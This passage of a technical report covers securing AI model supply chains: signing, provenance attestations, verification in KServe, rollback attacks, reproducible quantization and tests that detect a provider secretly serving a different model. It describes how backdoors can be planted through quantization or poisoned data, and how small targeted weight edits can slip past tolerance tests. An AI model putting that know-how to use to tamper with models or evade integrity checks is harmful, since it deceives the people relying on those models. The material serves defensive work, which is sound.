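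Someone who copies Tarnside's private key can sign false models on their own machine, and the company will have no record of it. Once the engineers find out, they have to make a new key, send its public half to every verifier and sign their current models again. Verifiers who keep the old key will go on accepting models the thief signs. Verifiers can't accept only the signatures made before the theft, because a signature from a bare key has no trustworthy date. If Tarnside used a certificate, the certificate authority can revoke it, but this protects only verifiers who check for revocation.

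Keyless signing leaves no long-lived key to steal, so an attacker targets the engineer's account instead. Fulcio will issue a certificate to anyone who logs in as the engineer, and Sigstore's *Threat Model* says that such an attacker can sign anything the account has authority to sign. A compromised identity provider is worse because it can authenticate an attacker as any of its users. Sigstore urges signers to protect their accounts with a second login factor, but Fulcio cannot check whether they have.

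The theft does leave evidence in the public log. Verifiers should reject a certificate that doesn't appear there, so the thief has to create an entry to produce a usable signature. The log doesn't send alerts, so to detect the theft this way, Tarnside has to monitor the log for its own identities and investigate any signature that nobody in the company made.

Sigstore offers a free monitoring program, but the *Threat Model* says that the monitor matches identities in only one type of Rekor entry, hashedrekord. OMS signs a DSSE envelope, which normally produces a different type. The monitor may now support more types, and Tarnside could check by signing a test model and seeing whether an alert arrives.

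If someone steals an engineer's signing identity, Sigstore's *Don't Panic* recommends first blocking that identity in the verification policy. This stops new false models, but it also rejects genuine ones that the engineer signed earlier. Rekor records the time of each signature, so a more careful policy could still accept signatures from before the theft. The false entries stay in Rekor's log permanently. A 2025 talk at KubeCon, a conference on Kubernetes and related software, presented this as a problem for people who want to restore their reputation without giving up their identity.

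An intruder inside Fulcio could issue certificates in anyone's name. Sigstore would then have to withdraw trust from Fulcio's key, using a small set of root keys that different organisations hold offline. *Threat Model* gives the example of five root keys, with three needed to approve any change.

An attacker may not need a key or an account if they can alter the model before somebody signs it. Investigators of the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, found that the intruders had inserted their code while SolarWinds was building its software. The company's normal process then signed the result. CoSAI cite the attack as a case of leaked signing keys, but it fits better as a case of tampering before signing. Because an insider could tamper with a model between training and publication, CoSAI recommend signing it as soon as training ends. They also see value in signing it again at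 publication. NVIDIA sign models just before publishing them to NGC.

### Claims about how a model was made

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which data went into a model and which program trained it, neither of which an OMS signature records. CoSAI gives its general form as a claim by identity A that process P produced model X from inputs I. CoSAI also describes claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a benchmark. Both kinds of claim can use the in-toto statement format, and in-toto provides templates for common ones.

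Provenance would help Tarnside because the original publisher's signature can't verify a model after fine-tuning changes its weights. The engineers can sign their own model and attach a statement that includes the base model's digest. If the base model later turns out to contain a backdoor, they can search their records for everything built on it.

How much to trust a provenance record depends on who could have written it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF project, grades software builds on this basis. Level 1 requires only that a record exists, and whoever ran the build could have made it up. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the record. Level 3 also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the user's commands. If Tarnside fine-tuned its models on a level 3 service, a thief with an engineer's password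 might be able to start a training run, but could not sign a record of a run that never happened.

SLSA was designed for ordinary software, where the source code largely determines the result, but a model also depends on its data. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, argue that SLSA and Sigstore largely overlook where the data came from and how a model has changed over time. They propose signing a fuller set of claims about training, including dataset versions, training code, random seeds and processor type. They describe a plan to test the idea but have no results yet.

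Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) built *Atlas*, a prototype that creates these records automatically. Atlas runs each stage of training inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's operator. The processor can sign a statement about the code it has loaded there. Atlas computes a digest of every file that enters or leaves the stage, then signs a record of the operation with a key generated inside the environment.

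Each record contains the digests of the records for its inputs, which links the stages into a chain. A verifier first checks the signatures and the files' digests, then checks whether the expected software ran in the protected environment, and finally follows the chain back as far as its policy requires. If a cloud provider swapped the dataset between two stages, the dataset's digest at the start of the second stage would not match its digest at the end of the first.

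The three Intel researchers tried this while fine-tuning BERT, an older and fairly small language model, and a model that ranks search results. Training took less than 8% longer in every test, though they call their measurements preliminary. They based their security analysis on the design and report no attempt to break the system. They also describe support for attestation on graphics processors as a difficulty, which matters because companies train most large models on those chips.

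Atlas reduces the need to trust the cloud provider and the hub, but its threat model still assumes that the hardware has no known flaws and that the operators of the log and the verification service behave properly. The threat model does include dishonest model producers, and the chain makes it harder for them to hide an input. However, if a producer uses a dataset that somebody has already poisoned, Atlas will accurately record its digest but won't detect the poisoning, so someone still has to examine the data.

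The same problem is worse when people write and sign their own claims. Tarnside's engineers could sign a statement that they removed customers' names from the training data, and be wrong or lying. CoSAI answers that customers who discover a false claim can stop trusting its signer. This gives a well-known company a reason to be truthful, but is less of a deterrent to an anonymous publisher who can open another account. In both cases, customers have already used the model by the time they discover the false claim.

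### How far signing has spread

CoSAI's paper describes three levels of maturity. The first is a basic signature, the second links a model's signature to those of its dependencies, and the third adds structured claims that software can check against a policy. When the paper came out in September 2025, the OMS library provided the basic signature, and CoSAI described support for signed provenance as an aim for future releases.

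Version 1.0 of the library was released on 4 April 2025. In the announcement, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) wrote that hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face did not show whether an uploaded model matched what its developers had intended during training. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, published for the same release, proposed that hubs verify signatures on upload and that training libraries sign models automatically whenever a developer saves them.

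NVIDIA had started a month earlier, in March 2025, and has since signed every model it publishes in the NGC catalogue. It says this made NGC the first major hub to offer signing. Its illustration of the "Signed" badge shows a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. NVIDIA's signature on that copy lets a customer confirm that the files are the ones NVIDIA published, but it doesn't provide Meta's confirmation that they match the original.

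OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a different approach tried by Google's Kaggle, where the hub signs each model during upload using the uploader's Kaggle identity, so model authors don't have to do anything new. In one place the article describes OMS as integrated into Kaggle, but elsewhere it calls the work a prototype and an experiment, so Kaggle may not sign all its models.

This design would make signing almost effortless, but it would weaken the protection. Someone who stole an author's Kaggle password could upload a fake model and automatically get a valid signature for it. The signature also would not reveal tampering that happened before the upload. If a stranger registered the username of a deleted account, signatures could reveal the change of owner only if the hub gave the new owner a different signing identity.

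IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing setups. Red Hat offers its version of the signing tool as a technology preview.

Hugging Face has long supported a different kind of signature. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that the hub uses Git commit signing, in which a contributor signs a recorded change to a repository. A publisher can upload an OMS signature file beside the model like any other file, but OMS integration with the hub was still only a hope when Red Hat wrote about it in April 2025.

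None of these organisations says what share of public models is signed or how often anyone checks the signatures. Ordinary software offers a rough comparison. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports that Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures within 13 months of its public release, and that major package repositories for Python, Java and JavaScript have adopted it. That total counts signatures created, so it gives little indication of how many were verified.

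Most public models seem to have little provenance information to sign. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face. Only 29.6% named a base model, and only 7.1% named a training dataset. Uploaders fill in these tags themselves, with no supporting evidence. A model without a tag may still describe its data in the accompanying text, but software can't easily check that text against a policy.

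Verification has spread more slowly than signing. Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that publishers such as NVIDIA were signing models, while checks on the serving side remained manual.

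## Where to verify a model and how to stop old versions returning

A signature protects Tarnside's customers only if a program checks it before the model answers them. Google (2025) recommends a check at every step, including when a publisher uploads a model to a hub and when a company selects it for deployment. These early checks can't catch later changes. If Tarnside's engineers verify their model on Monday and an attacker overwrites "current" on Tuesday, a copy of the server that starts on Wednesday will load the attacker's files. At least one check must therefore happen just before the inference server loads the model, and which program can do it depends on how the files reach the server.

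### Four ways to deliver a model

Kubernetes runs programs in containers and starts each container from an image, a packaged set of files. It groups containers that work together into a pod. For example, one of Tarnside's pods holds vLLM and its helper programs. A company can also package a model as an image in the Open Container Initiative (OCI) format and store it in the same container registry as its software.

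Kliukovkin's July 2026 study compares four delivery paths in KServe. In the first, which Tarnside uses, the storage initializer downloads loose files from object storage, at an address that begins with s3://, gs:// or hf://. The other three paths start from a model image. A modelcar is a model image that runs as an extra container in the pod, and the inference server reads the files from there. KServe has treated modelcars as a stable feature since version 0.14. With an image volume, Kubernetes attaches the image to the server's container as a read-only folder, so the pod needs no extra container. *KEP-4639*, the Kubernetes proposal for this feature, presents it as a way to share files among containers without building them into the main image. Finally, the storage initializer can download a model image, which suits clusters too old for image volumes.

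| Path | Address begins with | What fetches the model | Machine keeps a copy for the next start | Admission control can tie the address to the bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelcar | oci:// | Container runtime | Yes | Yes |
| Image volume | oci+native:// | Kubernetes' agent on the machine | Yes | Yes |
| Image download by the initializer | oci+fetch:// | Storage initializer | No | No |
| Object storage | s3://, gs://, hf:// | Storage initializer | No | No |

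Keeping a copy makes later starts much faster. On a machine that had already served a 140 GB model, Kliukovkin measured a start time of 11.7 seconds with an image volume, compared with 40 minutes with object storage. The first start was slower with an image volume, taking 76 minutes instead of 39, because the container runtime writes the packed image to disk and then unpacks it. A company that often restarts models on the same machines would have a reason to switch to images even without the security benefit.

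### What admission control can check

Admission control is the step at which Kubernetes accepts or rejects a pod before placing it on a machine. At this step, policy programs such as Kyverno and Sigstore's policy-controller read the pod's specification and can verify the signatures on the images listed there.

Suppose Tarnside packages its model as an image and names that image by digest. The policy program finds a valid signature for the digest and admits the pod. Some minutes later the container runtime downloads the image, computes its digest and rejects anything that doesn't match. The policy program doesn't read the weights or need to, because the runtime accepts only the bytes that the signature covers. If Tarnside instead names the image by a tag such as "latest", somebody can move the tag between the two steps, and the runtime will download an image that the policy program didn't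 check.

With object storage, the specification contains an address such as "s3://tarnside-models/assistant/current". A policy program could compute a digest of the files in the bucket and write it into the specification, but an attacker can change the files before the download. Only a program that handles the download can compare the arriving bytes with the expected digest. KServe lists logging in to storage and using custom certificates for the connection among its storage initializer's capabilities, but not checking the files.

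A model registry adds another lookup after admission. *Model Registry Custom Storage Initializer* describes a KServe add-on that takes a model's name and version, looks up the files' location in the registry, and downloads them. Specifying "assistant, version 8" would therefore not guarantee which files the pod loads, because someone could edit the registry entry before the pod starts.

When the storage initializer downloads an image, policy programs don't apply the usual check, because the image's address appears in the specification only as a setting for the initializer, and they don't look for images there. Engineers could easily assume that a signed image is still checked.

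Even image volumes need extra work because, according to Kliukovkin, current policy programs find the image behind a volume only after custom configuration. Red Hat's *Add RHACS Support for Detecting and Scanning OCI Image Volumes (OpenShift 4.20)*, an unresolved feature request, notes that the company's cluster security product lists such volumes as "unknown". A team that moves its models to image volumes should confirm that its policy rejects an unsigned image.

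### Checking the download itself

For models in object storage, Kliukovkin proposes putting the check in the storage initializer, which handles every byte of the download. His design adds an optional verification block to the model's entry in the deployment specification. The block can hold an expected digest, a signature policy or both.

Digest pinning means writing the exact expected digest in the specification and refusing anything that doesn't match. Because a model is a folder of files, the pin covers the manifest of file digests. Pinning catches corrupted or altered files, as well as a name that somebody has pointed at a different model. An attacker who controls only storage could change a digest stored in the bucket but can't change the pin. However, an engineer has to edit the specification for every release. If the model comes from a hub address that follows the latest version, the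 publisher's next legitimate update will also fail the check.

A signature policy needs fewer edits because it states which identity or key must have signed the model, so a new release passes without anyone adding its digest to the policy. Kliukovkin adds the expected model name and, where available, its version. Without these details, an attacker could replace Tarnside's customer assistant with any other model the same engineers had signed, perhaps one built for the billing department.

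The operator then chooses what happens when verification fails. In enforce mode, the initializer stops with an error and the pod never starts serving. This applies to every failure of the check, including a missing signature file, a crashed verifier or a trust service that the verifier can't reach. Engineers call this failing closed. The strictness is necessary because an attacker who controls the bucket could otherwise delete the signature instead of having to forge one.

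In warn mode, the pod starts even if the model fails verification, and KServe records the failure as a status message, an event and a metric. This lets a company find its unsigned models before it begins blocking them. Warn mode gives no protection, so Kliukovkin wants operators to set a time limit on it. A platform team could tighten the policy one namespace (one team's section of the cluster) at a time. Only people with cluster-wide permissions could change a namespace's setting, so a careless team couldn't switch off its own checks.

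In enforce mode, an attacker who controls storage can damage the files to stop new pods from starting. Kliukovkin accepts this tradeoff, and it seems right for Tarnside, since an outage is visible and a false model may go unnoticed. The company would still have to plan for accidental outages. If it used keyless signatures and its verifier lost contact with Sigstore, no new copy of the assistant could start until the connection returned.

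KServe's developers have merged the image-volume path into the project's main code. When Kliukovkin wrote, they were still reviewing the initializer's image download and the verification design, and he had postponed verifying those downloads to a later stage. *Announcing KServe v0.18* (Spolti, 2026) describes the April release without mentioning image volumes for models or model verification, so engineers should confirm that their release includes the image-volume path. The verification design has a precedent in KServe, whose storage initializer can already decrypt encrypted models inside a trusted execution environment.

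Kliukovkin contributes to KServe and wrote the two new delivery paths and the verification proposal, so his assessment of them is not independent. He has published his test programs and raw data so others can repeat the measurements.

### The cost of hashing 140 GB

Computing a digest means reading every byte of a model, and a team may turn the check off if it delays each start too much. Kliukovkin measured the delay on one rented cloud machine with eight virtual processors and 32 GB of memory. The machine ran a single-node cluster and held the object store, so his measurements left out real network delays. His test files were mostly random data, with a tiny working model so that the server could answer a request.

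| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB | Added time at 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 s | 2,220 s | |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 s | 2,220 s | Under 0.1% |
| Hash after the download | 203.6 s | 3,407 s | 53% |

Hashing during the download adds almost no time because the bytes are already in memory. A separate check afterwards has to read the files again from disk, because 140 GB doesn't fit into 32 GB of memory. The extra 1,186 seconds work out at about 118 MB per second, close to the disk's limit of 131 MB per second, so a faster disk would have reduced the delay much more than a faster processor.

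The download must also be slow for hashing to add almost no time. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) estimate in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that an ordinary processor needs several minutes to compute a SHA-256 digest of 100 GB. At the speed of Kliukovkin's test, 100 GB takes about 26 minutes to download, so hashing can keep up. If a data centre delivers the same model in one minute, hashing can't keep up unless the program spreads the work over several processor cores.

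These figures cover only the digest. Kliukovkin has not measured the overhead of checking a signature, though it shouldn't grow with the size of the model. The storage initializer also ran out of memory on the 140 GB files until he raised its limit fourfold. An operator who turns on enforce mode should raise that limit first, because a crashed initializer blocks the pod just as a bad signature does.

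### Red Hat's validation operator

Engineers who don't want to wait for KServe can try the model validation operator, which Red Hat donated to the Sigstore project. A Kubernetes operator is a program that automates a task inside the cluster. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* explains how this one works.

1. An engineer writes a configuration entry that gives the location of the model and its signature, and the identity and issuer to expect.
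2. The engineer puts a particular label on each pod that uses the model.
3. When Kubernetes creates a pod with that label, the operator adds an extra container that runs before the inference server.
4. The extra container verifies the model with the OMS tool. If verification fails, the container exits with an error and the pod doesn't start.

The operator ignores pods without the label, so an engineer who forgets it gets an unverified model and no error message. Adding the label to a running pod has no effect until Kubernetes recreates the pod. A separate admission policy that rejects unlabelled model pods would catch a forgotten label.

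Sigstore describes the operator as alpha software and an early proof of concept. The operator supports only one configuration entry per namespace, and it verifies only files on volumes that the pod mounts, such as a persistent disk or a bucket that appears to the pod as a folder. Kliukovkin criticises it because it isn't connected to KServe's storage addresses or download code and has no option to pin a digest. His own proposal competes with the operator, but the limitation does affect Tarnside, whose engineers would have to change how they deliver the model before they could use it. Sigstore plans to add support for model images and a check at admission.

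### Serving version 7 again

Suppose Tarnside signs version 7 of its assistant in February. On 2 March the engineers discover that it tells customers they can ship lithium batteries without declaring them. They train and sign version 8 and publish it on 4 March at 15:00. An attacker who controls the bucket has kept a copy of version 7 and its signature, and now replaces version 8 with them.

If an attacker sends the old version 7 files in place of version 8, a signature check accepts them because the engineers signed them and nobody has changed them since. The attacker therefore doesn't need to steal a key. This is a rollback attack if the victim had already received version 8. In a freeze attack, the victim keeps receiving version 7 and never learns that version 8 exists.

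Ordinary software had this problem long before model signing. In *A Look In the Mirror*, Cappos, Samuel and colleagues studied ten popular package managers, the programs that install and update software. An attacker running a malicious mirror could exploit all ten, despite their security mechanisms.

Digest pinning stops the attack on Tarnside if the specification contains the digest of version 8. A signature policy stops it only if the policy requires version 8 by number. Either way, the engineers have to edit the specification for each release. For new versions to go live automatically, the server needs another way to learn which version is current, which Kliukovkin lists as an open question for his design.

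### Version numbers, expiry dates and separate keys

The Update Framework is a specification for delivering software updates safely even when an attacker controls the download server. It adds small signed files, called metadata, that describe which release is current. Each metadata file has a version number and an expiry date, and different keys sign files with different purposes.

The targets file lists the digest and size of each file in a release, which in Tarnside's case would be the model. The snapshot file lists the current version number of the other metadata. The timestamp file points to the current snapshot, and a machine signs a fresh one at short intervals. In VMware's example, version 2 of the timestamp file points to version 2 of the snapshot and expires exactly 14 days later than the previous timestamp file. A root file lists the keys that may sign each of the other three.

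Under this scheme, a program at Tarnside would fetch the timestamp file before starting the assistant and check the file's signature, version number and expiry date. It would then use the version numbers to find the snapshot and targets files, download the model, and compare the digests. The attacker would also have to supply the old metadata to bring version 7 back, because the new targets file no longer lists it.

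The version numbers prevent a rollback if the program keeps a record of the highest one it has accepted. Once it has accepted timestamp version 41, it will reject version 40. The Update Framework defines a rollback as installing something older than what the client already had on record as available. A new KServe pod starts with an empty disk, so it has no earlier version to compare against. Tarnside would have to store the highest version number outside the pod, where an attacker with access to the bucket can't change it. Otherwise, every start would count as a first installation.

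Expiry dates limit how long a freeze can last. The attacker can keep sending timestamp 40 but can't sign a later expiry date, so the program eventually refuses the timestamp. The attacker can then only block the update, which no update system can prevent. The Update Framework instead aims to make sure that someone notices when a client stops getting updates.

The separate keys limit the damage if one is stolen. Tarnside's engineers need the targets key only when they release a model, so they can keep it offline. The timestamp key has to stay on a machine that signs automatically, where an intruder can reach it more easily. A thief with only that key can keep declaring an old release current, but can't get a forged model accepted, because the digests come from the targets file. The engineers can then use their root keys to name a new timestamp key. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) argued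 for this kind of protection in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, after finding that the update systems of the time had little or no defence against a stolen key.

A thief can also misuse the version numbers, in what The Update Framework calls a fast-forward attack. If the thief signs a timestamp numbered four million, a program that remembers that number will reject the genuine timestamp, numbered 42, as a rollback. To recover, Tarnside has to replace the key and have its programs discard the remembered number.

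### Choosing an expiry date

The time for which an attacker can pass off version 7 depends on when Tarnside last signed a timestamp for it. Suppose a machine signs a new timestamp every day at 09:00, valid for seven days. Version 8 comes out on 4 March at 15:00, so the last timestamp for version 7 dates from 09:00 that morning and expires on 11 March at 09:00. The attacker can present version 7 as current for 6 days and 18 hours after the release of version 8. In general:

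exposure = validity period − time since the last signing

The exposure is longest when the machine signed just before the release, and shortest when it was about to sign again.

| Timestamp valid for | Machine signs every | Exposure after a new release |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1 day | 13 to 14 days |
| 7 days | 1 day | 6 to 7 days |
| 24 hours | 6 hours | 18 to 24 hours |
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 50 to 60 minutes |

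A shorter period leaves less time to repair the signing machine. If the machine breaks just before it is due to sign, the newest timestamp will expire after the smaller time in the last column. With 24-hour timestamps, Tarnside might have 18 hours to fix the fault before its pods could no longer start. The calculation also assumes correct clocks, since a machine whose clock is a week behind will accept timestamps for a week after they expire.

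The table covers only the time during which a pod can start with version 7. A pod that starts a minute before the timestamp expires can keep serving version 7 for as long as it runs. If Tarnside uses seven-day timestamps and replaces each pod after at most ten days, some customers could get answers from version 7 for up to 17 days after version 8 is released. To shorten this period, the company could replace pods more often or have them check for a newer version while running.

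Regular signing adds a lot of complexity for a company with one assistant. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular signatures, or "heartbeats", by far the most controversial part of the framework and says they address a fairly narrow threat. Tarnside would probably do better to pin the digest of version 8 and edit the specification for each release. A model hub, or a company that updates hundreds of models automatically, has more reason to sign timestamps.

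Anyone who adopts the framework should serve clients an old release to test whether they reject it. Cybersecurity Help describes a flaw in the framework's Go implementation, which handled rollback checks incorrectly for every metadata role except root. A remote attacker could therefore force clients to install older software.

### Between the check and the use

Verifying a model shows only what its files contained when the check ran. In Kliukovkin's design, the storage initializer verifies the model and leaves it on a volume that the pod's containers share. The inference server can only read that volume, but a compromised helper container with write access, or an administrator who can run commands inside the pod, could alter the weights before vLLM loads them. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

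If vLLM crashes days after the model was checked, Kubernetes may restart only its container and not run the storage initializer again, so the server loads whatever is on the volume by then without checking it again. Replacing the whole pod forces a new check but requires another download. If engineers want to save time by recording which models have already passed, Kliukovkin insists that they file those records under the model's digest and never under a mutable address such as "current".

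The validation operator can leave a wider gap between verification and loading when the pod mounts a bucket as a folder. The verifying container reads the files through that folder, and the inference server later reads them again. An attacker with write access to the bucket could replace the files between the two reads. Copying the model to local disk before the check, then loading that copy, would prevent this.

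*Sentry* verifies a model at the last stage of loading by hashing its weights after they reach the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) that will run it, so a change on disk or during loading changes the digest. This also suits systems that send weights straight from storage to the GPU, bypassing the main processor, because a conventional check in those systems would need an extra copy.

Ordinary hashing works through a file in order, which makes poor use of a GPU's thousands of parallel units. *Sentry* therefore uses a Merkle tree. It cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes many blocks at once. It then hashes the digests in pairs, repeating until one digest remains. A change to any block changes that final digest, which the program compares with the signed one.

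Gan and Ghodsi, who built the system at Purdue University, compared it with Sigstore-style hashing on a 64-core AMD processor. Their fastest version, running on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, was 11 to 269 times as fast. The speedup was smallest for GPT-2 with SHA-256, which modern processors have special instructions to compute, and largest for GPT2-XL with SHA-3. The fastest version needed only 54 MB of extra GPU memory for GPT2-XL, which took up 8.6 GB.

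The advantage over current signing software may be smaller, because the baseline hashed each model in sequence, while the OMS tool can hash files and parts of files in parallel. The largest model tested was GPT2-XL, with 1.6 billion parameters. A 140 GB model would not fit in the test GPU's 48 GB of memory, and the tests didn't measure how the method performs when a model is spread across several GPUs. Faster hashing would have saved little time on Kliukovkin's 140 GB download, because the disk was the bottleneck. *Sentry* would help more when the files are already on a fast local disk and the server reloads them often.

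The design's model digest covers only the weights, so Tarnside would still need to verify the tokenizer and other files separately. The design also assumes that the machine running the verification can be trusted and that the attacker acts before the weights reach the GPU.

Spoczynski and Melara, two Intel researchers, consider an attacker who does not meet those assumptions. Someone with access to GPU memory, or to the connection between the main processor and the GPU, could change the weights after a check on the main processor. They propose hashing the weights on the GPU inside a hardware-protected boundary and having the hardware sign a statement about the result. Their comparison lists GPU hashing as available now, but hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as dependent on Intel's future TDX Connect. Until those protections are available, an intruder who controls the machine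 could make the checking program report success whatever the GPU holds.

A check at loading time also misses later changes to the weights. A memory fault or a malicious device could alter them while the model is running, and a caller who reaches the management interface could replace them with a single request. Spoczynski and Melara give an example command that re-checks a running model every 30 seconds and sends an alert if it has changed. Such a check has to hash the weights in GPU memory to catch either kind of change, because the files on disk may still match their signature.

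## Checking which model is really running

A developer's signature covers only the original weights, so it can't verify a quantized copy that somebody else made. Customers of a hosted model have no files to check.

### Rebuilding a quantized copy

Suppose Tarnside's engineers want to run a small model on the laptops in the company's depots. The model's full-precision weights don't fit on a laptop, so the engineers download a quantized copy. A stranger made it with llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on ordinary computers, and uploaded it as a GGUF file.

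To make a simple 4-bit copy, the program divides the weights into small blocks, chooses a scale for each block, and replaces each weight with one of 16 whole numbers. With a scale of 0.02, for example, a weight of 0.093 becomes 5, and the laptop later reads it as 5 × 0.02 = 0.10. The program searches for the scale that causes the least error. Some publishers also run the model on sample text to make a calibration file, which records how much each weight matters, and give that file to the program.

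Liu and Tsai tested whether an outsider could repeat this conversion and get exactly the same file. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, 198 of which contained GGUF weights. In each of these they looked for the original weights, the version of the quantizing program, any calibration file, and details of how the publisher had compiled the program. None of the 198 had all of these, partly because GGUF has no standard field for the version and compilation details. Up to 148 lacked only those details.

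The two researchers then tried to rebuild eight files from four of these repositories, all from one publisher who discloses more than most. With the published information alone, they reproduced one file. Two undisclosed settings explained most of the failures:

- **The recipe.** The publisher had stored some parts of the models more precisely than the named format normally does. The researchers could read these choices from the finished file.
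- **The rounding.** Some compilers combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. This tiny difference can make the program choose another scale and so store different numbers.

With both settings, they rebuilt seven of the eight files bit for bit on x86 processors and five on arm64, the type in Apple's laptops. The two files that failed only on arm64 differed from the originals only in how they stored blocks of zeros. The file that failed on both came from an older release of llama.cpp, and the researchers never found the publisher's setup.

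They couldn't recreate one model's calibration file either. They used the same sample text, but none of the file's 186 entries matched exactly, and quantizing the model with their version changed 141 of its 335 weight arrays. A publisher therefore has to supply the original calibration file.

A compiler setting that turns off the combined operation is a simple fix for the rounding problem. With it, both types of processor produced identical files in all four formats tested, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model checked. In September 2026, a proposal to add this setting to llama.cpp was still open.

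### What a signature on the copy leaves open

The stranger could sign the quantized file. Tarnside would then know who published it, but not whether it was faithfully made from the developer's weights, because someone who plants a backdoor during quantization can still sign the result with a valid signature.

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a list of everything that went into the quantized copy, including the digest of the original weights, the recipe, the calibration file and the compilation details. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and record in a public log whether their copy had the same digest as the published one. Tarnside could read the results without rebuilding anything.

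Exact rebuilding catches any change made during quantization, but it misses harmful source weights. An attacker can prepare full-precision weights that behave well until they are quantized. An honest conversion then produces a harmful copy, and everyone who rebuilds it gets the same digest. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a proposal for an internet standard, cites a success rate of 88.7% for such attacks. Liu and Tsai ran published attack code on a small model and did not get a working backdoor, though they call this a preliminary attempt.

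The person who quantizes the model can also supply a harmful calibration file, tokenizer or chat template. The signed list records which files they used, but someone still has to inspect those files.

A verifier who can't reproduce the file exactly might accept small differences. Liu and Tsai found that in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, an attacker could make about two million small changes, just under 0.2% of the quantized weights they examined, without exceeding the differences between honest rebuilds.

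Random changes on this scale may do little, but targeted ones can control an answer. The researchers altered only the stored numbers for one word and got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Their statistical tests did not detect the edits. The method worked on two of three prompts, so a file can pass a tolerance test and still be unsafe. Sharif's proposal relies partly on such a test, in which verifiers reject a quantized model if the error in any layer is too large.

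### How many pieces to check

Rebuilding a whole model takes time, so a verifier might rebuild randomly chosen pieces instead. In llama.cpp's main formats, a natural piece is a group of 256 weights. If an attacker has altered a share p of the pieces, a random piece is intact with probability 1 − p, and k random pieces are all intact with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of finding the tampering is therefore:

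P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.2%, a verifier who wants a 95% chance of detection needs 0.998^k to be no more than 0.05, so k must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.998, or about 1,500 pieces.

| Share of pieces altered | Pieces to check for 95% detection |
|---|---|
| 40% | 6 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 |
| 100 pieces out of 27 million | About 809,000 |

Changing a small share of the weights can affect a much larger share of the pieces. If an attacker scatters changes at random over 0.2% of the weights, about 40% of the pieces contain at least one altered weight, and six checks are enough. An attacker who concentrates the changes in a few pieces is much harder to catch.

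The last row uses Liu and Tsai's example of a model with seven billion parameters. To check each piece, the verifier also needs the matching part of the original weights. If the developer signed only one digest for the whole file, the verifier must download all 14 GB to confirm that part. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend rebuilding the entire model where possible. Sampling also works only if the pieces can be rebuilt exactly, because otherwise a genuine piece can look altered.

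### What a remote customer is owed

When Tarnside sends overflow traffic to an outside company, it receives only text and a bill. Zhou and colleagues, at Peking University, define what the company owes its customer as service integrity. For every request x, two conditions must hold:

D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε

c(S, x) = π(τ(x))

In the first condition, M\* is the model in the contract and S is whatever the company actually runs. A language model picks its words partly at random, so M\* and S each have a range of possible answers with different probabilities. D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and ε is an agreed allowance for harmless numerical differences between machines.

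The second condition is that the amount charged, c, must equal the published price, π, for the number of tokens the service actually used, τ. Customers can't easily check this for reasoning models, because the provider also charges for hidden text that the model writes before it answers. The hidden tokens often outnumber the visible ones by more than ten to one.

One answer can't show whether either condition holds, because the right model may give Tarnside a poor reply by chance. Zhou and colleagues surveyed 120 studies, and only seven dealt with service integrity. They also compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found none that requires providers to let customers verify which model answered.

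### Comparing many answers

A customer can send the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then test whether both sets of answers could come from the same distribution. This method, called model equality testing, is the only check on service integrity in Zhou and colleagues' survey that customers can run without the provider's help. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of altered models.

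An honest provider can fail this kind of test if it uses a different temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, or adds its own instructions in a system prompt. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that such system prompts can make honest providers fail text-based tests.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that accounts for these settings. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights but needs nothing from the provider except the text of its answers.

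1. The auditor runs each answer through their own copy of the model and measures how surprising each token is. A token with probability q has a surprise of −log q.
2. They subtract the surprise that the model would expect at that point, add up the differences over the answer, and divide by the standard deviation. The result is a score z, which should usually be near zero for a genuine answer.
3. They adjust the temperature in their own calculation until the scores of the whole batch balance around zero. Honest settings tend to shift all the answers together, so this removes much of their effect.
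4. They count the answers with z above 3. If there are more than honest settings would normally produce, they flag the provider.

The test can catch a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model, because the substitute's answers stand out individually. The researchers tried 16 combinations of substitute model and request type. In 13 of them, the test detected the substitute at least 69% of the time when it answered 10% of 200 requests. The researchers built these mixtures from real answers by the substitutes and answers they generated with the claimed model. Two earlier tests, adjusted to accept the same honest settings, detected none of the main substitutes at that rate.

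On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. The researchers analysed another ten separately because they used 4-bit weights, added their own system prompts or ignored the requested temperature. Tarnside should therefore find out how its provider runs the model before relying on the 6.9% figure.

The test's weakest result is the one most relevant to model version spoofing. The researchers replaced some answers from Qwen3.8-27B with answers from the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B. With ordinary user settings and 200 requests, the test caught a 10% substitution 69% of the time when the older model's answers came from an outside provider. When they came from the developer's own platform, the test never caught the substitution, even with 400 requests. An outdated version can evidently be harder to detect than an unrelated model.

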